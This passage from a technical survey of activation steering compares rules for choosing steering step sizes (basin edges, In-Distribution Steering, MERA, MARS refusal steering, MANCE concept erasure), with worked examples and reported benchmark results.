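Correction between successive layers is a less likely cause of plateaus. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The paper suggests this as a reason why steering needs such large strengths. But GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without this cancellation. The cancellation also grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, so it would weaken small and large steps by a similar fraction instead of suppressing only the small ones.

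The accounts differ on what determines a safe step length. If the network corrects errors concept by concept, a plateau's length depends mainly on how closely the move aligns with a concept's direction. If activations sit in basins, the length depends on the distance to the basin's edge, which varies with the starting point even when the direction is fixed.

### Do artificial activations have plateaus?

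Steering produces activations that no prompt produced, so it matters whether these activations also have plateaus. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). A real activation in GPT-2 small uses about 21 of these directions, and one accounts for about half of the total. In a simple version, they replaced each direction with another that occurs about equally often and kept the original coefficient. In a more careful version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest direction and the rest.

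Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations toward different targets in steps of 0.5 units and recorded where the output changed fastest. Carefully built artificial activations worked almost as well as real ones as targets. The fastest change came after an average of 20.6 units toward another real activation, 21.7 toward a carefully built artificial one, 24.8 toward a simple artificial one and 26.2 toward a random point.

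The output changed sooner when the starting point was an artificial activation of either kind than when it was a real one. The careful versions did no better than random points, and the simple versions did worse. The autoencoder's errors did not cause this, because real activations kept their plateaus after it compressed and reconstructed them. A steered activation can therefore appear to have the right components and still lie where a small further change, such as adding a second steering vector, has a large effect on the output.

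### Choosing a step near a boundary

A longer step has little effect within a plateau, but a small addition at the plateau's edge can change the answer. *Finding features in transformers* (2026), a preliminary study of contrastive directions, links these edges to changes in generated text. One of its authors reports in a comment that, when they rotated English activations toward Mandarin in Qwen3, the output began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% near 20 degrees.

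The derivative at the starting point doesn't show where a plateau ends. In the GPT-2 experiments, the plateaus sloped gently. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved toward another real activation, the slope stayed constant to within 10% for the first 12 units on average, and the output changed fastest at about 21 units. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the derivatives of the feed-forward layers spiked at the boundary.

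Suppose the final activation moves 1 unit per unit of step, and crossing a boundary at 20 units adds a further 50. The derivative at the starting point correctly predicts a change of 19 for a step of 19 units, but for a step of 21 it predicts 21 when the true change is 71. Any step rule based on local derivatives has this problem. The feedback rule from numerical optimisation could make it worse, because the ratio of actual to predicted change is 3.4, high enough for that rule to allow a longer next step. In optimisation, a larger improvement than predicted is good, but in steering, a much larger change than predicted may mean that the activation has entered a different region.

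Finlayson and colleagues set the step size by locating the boundary. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. For each token, they measured how fast the output changed along the steering direction and stopped beyond the peak, where the rate of change had fallen to a minimum. The table gives the share of most-probable next tokens that were still not Chinese, not counting punctuation and other neutral tokens.

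| How the strength was chosen | English Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference of means | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Middle of the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, in hindsight | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basin rule achieved 9% of the possible improvement over the best fixed strength on Wikipedia and 37% on other text. It helped more where the fixed strength had not been tuned, as expected if basin edges vary between activations. But reaching the middle of the next basin often didn't produce a Chinese token when another strength would have. The test checked only the script of the next token, so it doesn't show whether the rule produces better Chinese.

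A single well-placed step can change a whole reply. In one example, Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering.

### Smooth averages from sudden changes

Steering sweeps can produce smooth probability curves even if the output for each activation changes suddenly, because the boundary lies at a different distance for each prompt. In the GPT-2 experiments, the distance to the fastest change had a mean of 20.6 units and a standard deviation of 5.2. If those distances are normally distributed and each output changes all at once, a step of 10 units changes the output for 2% of prompts, 15 units for 14%, 20 for 46%, 25 for 80% and 30 for 96%. The average over prompts is then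 a smooth S-shaped curve.

A strength chosen from this curve is a compromise between prompts. At 20 units, about half of the outputs have changed almost completely and the rest hardly at all. Increasing every step to 25 units changes about another third, but also pushes the first half further past their boundaries. Medians also hide variation between anchors. In Gemma, the wealth and gender directions had a larger effect than a random direction for most anchors at every angle, but that share was as low as 63% at some angles.

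The choice of output measure can also produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. Suppose a token's log-odds start at −10 and rise by 1 for every unit of step. Its probability is 0.00005 at the start, 0.007 after 5 units, 0.5 after 10 and 0.993 after 15. This looks like a plateau and a boundary, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same problem with KL divergence, which produced a step-like curve even when they moved the activation just before the logits, where no later layers could correct the change. Distances between final activations avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of plateaus than probabilities are.

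## The largest step that stays inside the target distribution

Finlayson and colleagues gave each token its own step length, but they had to measure the model's output along the steering direction to find the edge of a basin. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a distribution to the activations of examples that show the wanted behaviour, then moves each new activation as far along the steering vector as it can go without leaving that distribution. It calculates the step length with a short formula, without running any later layers.

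### Describing the target region

In-Distribution Steering (IDS) starts from a difference-of-means vector at each layer, computed from the last token of each prompt. It also needs the shape of the target region to decide how far to move along that vector. The full covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a few hundred examples cannot determine.

Vogels and colleagues therefore use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. They keep only the leading components, which together account for 40% of the variance.

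Within these components, they use the Mahalanobis distance D to measure how far an activation is from the target mean. If yᵢ is the activation's offset from the mean along the i-th axis of the target cloud, and λᵢ is the variance of the target examples along that axis, then

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

An offset of 4 units counts as 4 along an axis with a standard deviation of 1, but as 2 along an axis with a standard deviation of 2. Points with the same D therefore form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the direction where the target examples vary most. Vogels and colleagues set the boundary ε at the 95th percentile of D, so the ellipsoid at D = ε contains 95% of the target examples.

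They steer only at layers where the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it, with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines missed examples and false alarms into one number, and the best score is 1.

### Solving for the step

IDS looks for the largest α that keeps h + αv inside the ellipsoid. Let d be the activation's offset from the target mean and w the steering vector, both limited to the retained components and rescaled so that the target cloud has unit spread in every direction. The steered activation is on the boundary when ‖d + αw‖² = ε², which gives a quadratic equation:

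aα² + bα + c = 0, with a = ‖w‖², b = 2w·d and c = ‖d‖² − ε²

The quadratic equation's two solutions are the strengths at which the line enters and leaves the ellipsoid, and IDS uses the larger one. If the equation has no real solution, the line misses the ellipsoid, and IDS instead uses α = −b/2a, which moves the activation to the point on the line closest to the target mean.

Suppose two components remain, the target mean is (4, 0), the variances are 1 and 4, the boundary is ε = 2 and the steering vector is (2, 0). Starting from (0, 2), the equation for α is 4α² − 16α + 13 = 0, which has solutions of about 1.13 and 2.87. The table shows the results for this and other starting points.

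| Start | α | End | Distance moved | D at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2.87 | (5.73, 2) | 5.73 | 2 |
| (0, 6) | 2 | (4, 6) | 4 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 1 | (6, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−40, 2) | 22.87 | (5.73, 2) | 45.73 | 2 |

From (0, 2), a strength of 1.13 would already bring the activation into the target region, but IDS continues past the mean and stops at the far boundary. From (0, 6), the steering line misses the region because the activation is too far to the side. The fallback moves the activation level with the mean and leaves it outside the region, at a distance of 3. The method's name is misleading here, and experimenters should record how often this happens.

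Because IDS always steps toward the far edge of the target distribution, it moves even an activation that starts at the target mean, strengthening behaviour the model already shows. An activation already on the far edge gets α = 0, so if a step at one layer carries over to the next layer, the step there should be small.

The boundary limits where the activation ends up but not how far it travels, as the last row shows. A trust radius does the reverse. For example, the sphere in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* is centred on the starting activation, whereas the ellipsoid is centred on the target mean.

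With more components, the step can go far past the mean. If the target cloud is Gaussian and 20 components remain, the 95% boundary is at D² = 31.4. For an activation with typical offsets in the 19 directions at right angles to w, those directions contribute about 19 to D², which leaves 12.4 for the steering direction. The step therefore ends √12.4, or about 3.5, standard deviations past the mean. Fewer than one target example in 4,000 lies that far along this direction, even though the endpoint's overall distance is within the normal range. Herbster and colleagues also set their target a number of standard deviations past the mean, but they choose that number directly.

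### MERA takes the smallest sufficient step

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, had earlier proposed nearly the opposite rule. Their method, MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), moves an activation only until it meets a threshold. They designed it to correct wrong answers, so they trained a linear probe, w·h, to predict the model's error from its activation. The error is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the predicted error is above a threshold τ, the change to the activation is

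((τ − w·h)/‖w‖²)·w

and otherwise MERA leaves the activation alone. If w has length 0.1 and τ is 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 moves 3 units and one with 0.5 moves 1 unit. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to keep models in their default persona, has the same form.

In the two-component example, a comparable rule would raise the first coordinate to at least 4. It would move (0, 2) to (4, 2) and leave (5, 2) unchanged, while IDS would move both to (5.73, 2). The rule doesn't use the second coordinate, so it would shift (0, 6) by the same amount as (0, 2).

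Hedström and colleagues choose τ separately for each task. They try ten values on labelled questions that they did not use to train the probe, and keep the best one only if the gain in accuracy is larger than

√(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

where K is the number of thresholds tried, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 500, the gain must exceed 8.7 percentage points. If no threshold passes, MERA does not steer at all on that task.

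They defined Steering Performance Impact (SPI) to score the results. If steering improves accuracy, SPI is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and if steering reduces accuracy, SPI is the negative of the share of right answers it loses. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% gives an SPI of 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25.

The MERA experiments covered three small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on five classification tasks, with answers read in two ways. Of the 60 resulting scores for MERA, 24 were positive, 34 were zero and two were −0.01. The best was 0.87, on spam detection. Only 3 of the 24 scores on two subsets of MMLU were positive. Most of the zeros probably come from the strict bound, which prevents harm but also rejects modest real improvements. One fixed difference-of-means vector, applied without such a check, left a Llama model with no correct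 answers on spam detection when the answer was read from its generated text.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later compared MERA with their own gated steering methods on toxicity. Applying MERA to the basic steering method improved it in every case. In one Gemma model, MERA roughly matched the gated version of that basic method. In the other models, it lost more MMLU accuracy than any of their gated methods did for the same reduction in toxicity.

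### Results on multiple-choice tasks

Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their seven datasets covered spam detection, MMLU and five behaviours, including hallucination and "myopic reward", a preference for immediate benefits over later ones. Each model answered with a single token. They compared IDS with MERA and with difference-of-means steering at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and used the same IDS settings throughout. The table shows SPI averaged over the six models.

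| Task | IDS | MERA | α = 1.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Spam | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MMLU | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All seven | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 3.07 |

IDS had the highest average in five of the six models, and MERA was ahead in Llama-3.1-8B. Both did much better than fixed strengths on myopic reward.

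The exception is MMLU, where IDS lost 28% of the correct answers in the smaller Qwen model and 49% in the larger one. A fixed strength of 1 lost only 2% in the smaller model and corrected 7% of the wrong answers in the larger. Correct answers to questions about law, physics and history may not share a target region. If they don't, a step to the edge of a fitted ellipsoid is just a large disturbance. IDS can skip layers where the vector classifies examples poorly, but no calibration step stops it from steering on a task where steering lowers accuracy.

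Vogels and colleagues tested a modified version of MERA that used the difference of means instead of the error probe and calibrated the threshold only on the spam data. On MMLU, this version lost 51% of the larger Qwen model's correct answers. The original method would have tried new thresholds for each task and could have abstained from steering on MMLU.

A threshold on v·h is also hard to transfer between tasks because it depends on the length of v. If v = (2, 0) in one task, a threshold of 8 moves activations to a first coordinate of 4. If v = (1, 0) in another, the same threshold moves them to 8. If the second task's target mean is also at 4, with a standard deviation of 1, the activations overshoot it by 4 standard deviations. The comparison therefore shows that IDS works across tasks without being retuned, but it understates how well MERA could perform with its usual calibration.

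### Results on generated text

For generated text, GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply showed the target behaviour. In the hallucination task, that behaviour was inventing plausible details that were not in the source, so a high score means that steering made the model less faithful. The table again shows averages over the six models.

| Method | Hallucination: SPI | Perplexity | Myopic reward: SPI | Perplexity | All three tasks: SPI | Perplexity |
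|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 3.7 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| α = 1 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

On the third task, refusal, steering at strength 1 nearly matched IDS on SPI (0.84 against 0.86) and had lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8). MERA had an average SPI of −0.22 and a perplexity of 14.5.

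IDS and MERA were therefore about equal on the first two tasks, and the large gap in their overall averages comes from the third. Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapse on the third task to larger average strengths. But in Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average strength was almost the same on all three tasks, between 0.27 and 0.28, and the text became much less plausible on only one. The direction of the vector, or where in the network the largest steps were taken, must also matter.

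Averaged over the three tasks, strength 1 gave lower perplexity than IDS in every model, partly because it steered so little on hallucination and myopic reward. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over all layers and token positions was 0.08, compared with 0.21 for IDS on hallucination and 0.33 on myopic reward. Since it uses α = 1 wherever it steers, it must have steered at only about one position in twelve. IDS steered two and a half to four times as much on these tasks, and a fixed strength higher than 1.5, or applied at more layers, might have closed much of the gap. A sweep of fixed strengths at the same layers would show how much of the improvement comes from adapting the step.

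The replies were also short, at most 150 tokens, and the models always output the most probable next token, which encourages repetition. Repeated text can have low perplexity, so these scores cannot rule out the kind of degradation that Herbster and colleagues found over ten turns of conversation.

A comparison with prompting would also have been useful. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models over a range of strengths. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also causing more side effects, such as less relevant replies or lower exam scores. The 23 methods don't include IDS or MERA, but one of them varies the strength for each token. Its strongest version raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but with greater side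 effects than prompting, so adapting the strength is not enough by itself to beat a good prompt. Varying ε to draw the same kind of curve for IDS would show whether the ellipsoid gives a better trade-off between concept strength and side effects or only a good single setting.

### Changing the boundary and the number of components

Vogels and colleagues varied their settings on Gemma-2-2B with five datasets and found similar patterns in Gemma-2-9B. Moving the boundary outward improved SPI slightly. A weak effect is expected from the geometry, since much of the step often just covers the distance to the target region. In the two-component example, widening the boundary from 2 to 3 lengthens the step that starts at (0, 2) by only 19%, from α = 2.87 to 3.41. The step that starts at (0, 6) doesn't change, because the line touches the wider ellipsoid only at the point where the fallback had already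 placed the activation.

The test measured the change in behaviour but not perplexity. It shows, unsurprisingly, that a looser boundary does not weaken steering, but it provides no evidence that a tighter one preserves text quality. Testing that would require perplexity or coherence scores at each boundary.

SPI was highest and most stable when the components held 30% to 42% of the variance. Vogels and colleagues explain that distances become unreliable when there are too many dimensions. Keeping more components also changes the step length. In the Gaussian example, going from 20 to 100 components moves the endpoint from 3.5 to about 5 standard deviations past the mean, so SPI could fall because of overshooting as well as poor estimates. The F1 threshold mattered mainly above about 0.8, where the method steered at so few layers that its effect declined. The main experiments used 40% of the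 variance, within the best range, so their results may be a little optimistic if the same datasets guided that choice.

### The components outside the check

The remaining components hold about 60% of the variance, and IDS does not check them. It adds the full steering vector to the activation, including the part that lies in these components. An endpoint can therefore be inside the ellipsoid and still be far from every target example.

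Suppose the example has a third coordinate that the method ignores. The target examples have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 along it, and the steering vector is now (2, 0, 1). From (0, 2, 0), the method still gives α = 2.87, which moves the third coordinate to 2.87, more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. With all three coordinates included, the Mahalanobis distance is about 4.8, well outside the boundary of 2. Principal component analysis makes such cases more likely because it drops the directions with the least variation, where even a small move can be abnormal.

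There is evidence from image classifiers that these low-variance directions help to recognise unusual inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object and used Mahalanobis distances to tell its normal images from photographs of house numbers. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random unusual image scores as more unusual than a random normal one.

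| Components used | Recognising the object | Detecting unusual images (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| First 9, with about 70% of the variance | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Remaining 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The leading components held almost all the information needed to identify the object, but the remaining components were better for detecting out-of-distribution images. If language models behave similarly, the components IDS keeps would work well for judging whether an activation shows the target behaviour, but less well for judging whether it is normal. The analogy is imperfect because images of house numbers differ from ordinary photographs in many ways at once, while steering moves an activation along one known direction.

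Checking every component is difficult. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. The generative model that Luo and colleagues trained avoids this problem by learning from a billion activations, but it takes far more resources to build. A less demanding test is to set aside some target examples and compare their distances in the ignored components with those of steered activations. If the steered activations had much larger distances, the ellipsoid would still be useful for setting the step length, but it would be poor evidence that the result is in distribution.

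## A radius set by the distance to nearby activations

In-Distribution Steering needs enough examples to fit an ellipsoid, and it still leaves most of the variance unchecked. A simpler way to limit a step is to set the radius to all or part of the activation's distance from recorded activations. MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering) measures the distance to two centroids and makes one move of the full radius. MANCE (Manifold Aware Concept Erasure) measures the distance to individual neighbours and makes up to 60 moves, each about a tenth of the radius.

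### A refusal direction learned from text

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini developed MARS in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* to make models refuse unsafe images and videos. Models that accept images and videos usually contain a language model whose safety training used mostly text, because unsafe images are harder to collect.

MARS therefore learns its steering direction from text alone. It starts with 100 malicious and 100 ordinary instructions, and takes the last-token activations of the malicious ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered. The difference between the centroids of these two groups, rescaled to length 1, is the refusal direction d. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven such directions, built from different sets of prompts, and reports that each produces a different mix of refusal types.

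D'Incà and colleagues first tried a fixed strength:

h′ = h + α⟨h, d⟩d

Here ⟨h, d⟩ is the projection of the activation onto d. As α increased to 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refused more unsafe images but also more safe ones, and their accuracy on exam questions fell. In Gemma 3, refusal of unsafe images had already declined by α = 2. Refusals also depended on the layer. With α = 1 at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of safe images.

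### Centring and the one-sided gate

The models refused safe images because all image activations share a large component that points along the refusal direction. To estimate this component, D'Incà and colleagues ran each model on 128 randomly coloured images, which the network processes as images but which have no safe or unsafe content. They subtracted the average of these activations, μ_neu, from each new activation h, giving h_c = h − μ_neu. The activations for unsafe images then mostly lay on the refusal side, and those for safe images mostly on the other.

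The gate computes p = max(0, ⟨h_c, d⟩), and MARS steers an image's activation only if p is above zero, meaning that the activation lies further along the refusal direction than the average activation for coloured images. The full method made Molmo2 refuse 7.3% of safe images with centring and 99.2% without it. Using eight coloured images for the average instead of 128 changed refusal rates by no more than 5 percentage points.

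### A step as long as the distance to a centroid

The trust radius is the distance to the nearer of the accept and refuse centroids:

r = min(‖h_c − μ_acc‖, ‖h_c − μ_ref‖)

MARS then adds (r/p)·p·d to the activation, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The projection p cancels, leaving

h′ = h + r·d

So r is the length of the step rather than an upper limit on it. An activation that barely passes the gate moves the full distance r, while one just short of the gate doesn't move at all. Target projection, one of the methods that Herbster and colleagues tested, has a similar jump at its boundary.

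The step follows the refusal direction, which may not point at the centroid that set the radius. Let θ be the angle between d and the line to that centroid. The start, the end and the centroid form a triangle with two sides of length r, so the activation ends at a distance of

2r·sin(θ/2)

from the centroid. This is 0 when d points straight at the centroid, r at 60 degrees and 1.41r at 90 degrees. The move brings the activation closer to the centroid only if the angle is below 60 degrees.

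The table gives examples with the accept centroid at (−5, 0), the refuse centroid at (5, 0) and the refusal direction along the first coordinate. The gate opens when that coordinate is positive.

| Start | Step length r | Angle θ | End | Final distance from the refuse centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0° | (5, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 5 | 53° | (7, 4) | 4.5 |
| (2, 40) | 40.1 | 86° | (42.1, 40) | 54.6 |
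| (12, 0) | 7 | 180° | (19, 0) | 14 |

Moving the activation at (2, 40) three units along the refusal direction would bring it level with the refuse centroid. MARS moves it 40 units because it is far away in a direction unrelated to refusal. The activation at (12, 0) is already past the centroid, and MARS pushes it further.

Even a typical activation can lie far from the centroid at right angles to the refusal direction. In the earlier Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, a sample lies about 64 units from its own centroid. If the activations of refused prompts formed such a cloud, a typical one would get a 64-unit step nearly perpendicular to the line between it and the centroid, and would end about 90 units from the centroid. Real clouds are less extreme, but D'Incà and colleagues do not report step lengths or angles, so it is unclear how close their models come to this case.

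They justify the radius by arguing that moves within the sphere stay in the part of activation space that the training data covers. This doesn't follow from the geometry, because the sphere has the nearest centroid on its surface and none inside, and MARS usually leaves through a different point on the surface. The radius guarantees that an activation very close to either centroid hardly moves, but not that one further away ends near any known example.

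### Refusal rates and exam accuracy

MARS steers at one layer, which it chooses using scores based on text examples and the coloured images. Of the tokens the model generates, MARS steers only the first, because the start of a reply largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. They also tested the models on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images. Each cell gives the percentage without steering, then with MARS.

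| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

The text direction clearly transfers to images. It also raised refusal of unsafe images by 28.1 points in LLaVA 1.5, an older model that had refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions. Results varied more on videos, where refusal of unsafe inputs rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5.

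D'Incà and colleagues used a rough measure of refusal, counting any reply that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On a separate test of images designed to get around safety training, 88.3% of InternVL's steered replies counted as refusals, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of the replies safe. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were not judged safe. Phrase matching also doesn't show why a model declined. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes refusing a harmful request from declining because the image doesn't contain the answer. A step that made the model worse at interpreting images could also raise the measured refusal rate.

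Qwen3.5 lost about a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU, and its accuracy on the harder MMMU-Pro fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, although the model refused to caption only 0.6% of safe images. The gate may open more often for exam questions than for captioning, and whenever it opens, the activations move by the full step.

The other four models' MMMU scores changed by at most 0.1 points, probably because the gate stayed closed on nearly all the questions. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how a step of length r affects a model's answers. A version without the gate provides better evidence because it moves activations on the safe side by r in the opposite direction, toward acceptance. This step lowered the four models' accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by a modest 0.5 to 2.2 points.

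### The ablations leave the radius untested

D'Incà and colleagues removed layer selection, centring and the gate in turn, but never changed the radius rule. Their results therefore don't show that r works better than half of r, or than one fixed distance for every image. The fixed-strength runs don't isolate the effect of the radius rule either, because they also used uncentred activations and no gate. A direct test would multiply r by several factors, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 2, and include a fixed step equal to the average r.

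The version without layer selection steers at every layer, so it gives some indirect evidence about the effect of total distance. Each step still has the length its own radius allows, but as with activation capping, nothing limits the total distance over all layers. InternVL's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 36.5% to 18.0%, and Gemma 3's refusal of unsafe images fell from 43.3% to 0.8%, well below the rate without steering. Poor refusal directions at some layers may also have contributed, so these results don't prove that the total distance caused the drops.

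### Steering unfamiliar activations less

MARS takes a long step when an activation is far from both centroids, although the examples provide the least information about such activations. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use distance the opposite way. They point out that an activation can align with an unwanted direction and still be far from every example of the unwanted behaviour. MARS's gate checks only alignment.

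Their method scores how close a prompt's last activation is to the examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. It then compares the score with those of held-out prompts of the same kind as the examples. If q is the share of those prompts that are closer to the examples than the new one, the method multiplies the steering strength by

g = min(1, (1 − q)/(1 − c))

where c is a cut-off. With c = 0.9, a prompt at q = 0.8 gets full steering, one at q = 0.95 gets half, and one further from the examples than every held-out prompt gets none.

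Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate based on the distance to the nearest examples of unwanted behaviour, and added it to four steering methods in Llama-3.1-8B. They had fitted all four on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the gate, accuracy on mathematics problems and MMLU stayed close to the unsteered model's, but the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points compared with ungated steering.

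The experiment shows that distance can help decide whether to steer. But mathematics problems are easy to distinguish from TruthfulQA questions, so the result is weaker evidence about how step length should vary among prompts that need steering. The same gate might also fail in MARS's setting, where images differ from the text examples by design. A gate that skips unfamiliar inputs could turn off steering for the unsafe images it is meant to handle.

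### Following the local directions of natural activations

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) has a different goal, which is to remove a concept from activations while preserving everything else. For example, it might remove a person's gender from the activations of a biography but keep the profession. Instead of moving each activation toward a centroid, the method changes it until a classifier can no longer recover the concept, and tries to keep the activation among those that ordinary inputs produce.

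MANCE works in rounds. A small neural network, the probe, learns to predict the concept from the activations, and its gradient gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. Moving an activation freely in that direction could take it off the manifold, so MANCE finds the natural activations nearest to the current position and computes the directions in which they vary most. Similarly, neighbouring towns on a globe vary in position north–south and east–west but hardly at all in height.

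These local directions approximate the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at that point. MANCE keeps only the part of the gradient that lies within it and gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. It then rescales the result to length 1, giving u, and updates the activation:

x′ = x − λ⟨x, u⟩u

It finds new neighbours and a new u for every activation in every round. It also retrains the probe every eight rounds, because removing one clue to the concept can leave others. The search for neighbours always uses the unedited activations, because otherwise the edited points could drift together while still appearing close to their neighbours.

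### A cap that scales with the neighbourhood

The local radius rᵢ is the mean distance from the activation's current position to its nearest natural activations. MANCE requires each move to satisfy

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε·rᵢ

and takes the largest λ that does so, up to a maximum of 64:

λ = min(64, ε·rᵢ/|⟨x, u⟩|)

Avitan and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so when rᵢ = 20, the cap is 2 units. A projection ⟨x, u⟩ of 0.5 gives λ = 4 and a projection of 0.05 gives λ = 40, but the activation moves 2 units in both cases. As in MARS, the projection cancels, so the neighbourhood sets the step length. The exception is when the projection is very small. If it is 0.01, for example, λ stops at 64 and the activation moves only 0.64 units.

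With λ = 1, the update would remove the projection along u exactly. In the experiments on language models, λ averaged 29.31, so a typical update goes far past zero projection. In the example with λ = 40, the projection goes from 0.05 to −1.95. MANCE is therefore more accurately described as taking steps of a set length than as subtracting an unwanted component.

Like a fixed relative strength, a step set as a fraction of rᵢ scales with the length of a model's activations. If one model's activations are ten times as long as another's but otherwise arranged alike, their neighbours are ten times as far apart and each step is ten times as long. Within a model, the rule also allows longer steps where natural activations are sparse.

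Avitan and colleagues used ε = 0.1 in all 119 of their settings without retuning it, on activations with 768 to 5,376 dimensions. This shows that one value can work across models, but they report no results for other values, so their results don't show whether 0.1 is the best.

When activations vary in many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours can be almost as far away as a typical point. In a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 400 directions, two random points are typically about 28 units apart. The nearest of 7,200 points, the number of training examples in each language-model setting, is still about 25 units away. With 40 directions, the typical distance is about 9 units and the nearest point is about 6 away. In one comparison, Avitan and colleagues estimated that activations vary locally in 34 to 53 dimensions in the sycophancy data but in 365 to 461 in the gender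 data. A tenth of rᵢ is therefore a small part of the neighbourhood in both datasets, but in the gender data the neighbourhood may be almost as wide as the whole cloud.

### Comparison with a global step size

Avitan and colleagues experimented on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. In each model, they tried to remove gender, sycophancy or safety from the middle layer's activations. They then trained a new probe on the edited activations and measured leakage, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For each concept, they also measured accuracy on a control task that the edit was meant to preserve, such as identifying the profession in a biography.

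Their best version, MANCE++, first removes the concept's simpler traces with two standard projections. For comparison, they built a version that uses the full gradient and sets λ to 29.31 for every activation. The table gives each method's average leakage over the settings in which it kept the loss of control accuracy within a limit. The number of such settings, out of 39, is in brackets.

| Largest allowed loss on the control task | MANCE++ | Full gradient, global λ |
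|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 points (33) | 5.7 points (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 points (37) | 9.8 points (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 points (38) | 10.0 points (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 points (39) | 9.8 points (33) |

MANCE++ removed more of the concept and stayed within the limits more often. The global version's leakage was higher at the looser limits because those limits allow settings where the concept is harder to remove.

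Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tangent directions, but the global version also lacks the cap on each activation's step. Matching the average λ doesn't match the average distance moved, because each activation moves λ times its projection. With λ = 29.31, an activation with a projection of 0.5 moves 14.7 units and one with a projection of 0.05 moves 1.5, whereas both would move 2 units under the cap in the earlier example. Some of the global version's damage may come from a few very long steps. Testing the full gradient with the cap, and the tangent directions with a global λ, would separate the two causes.

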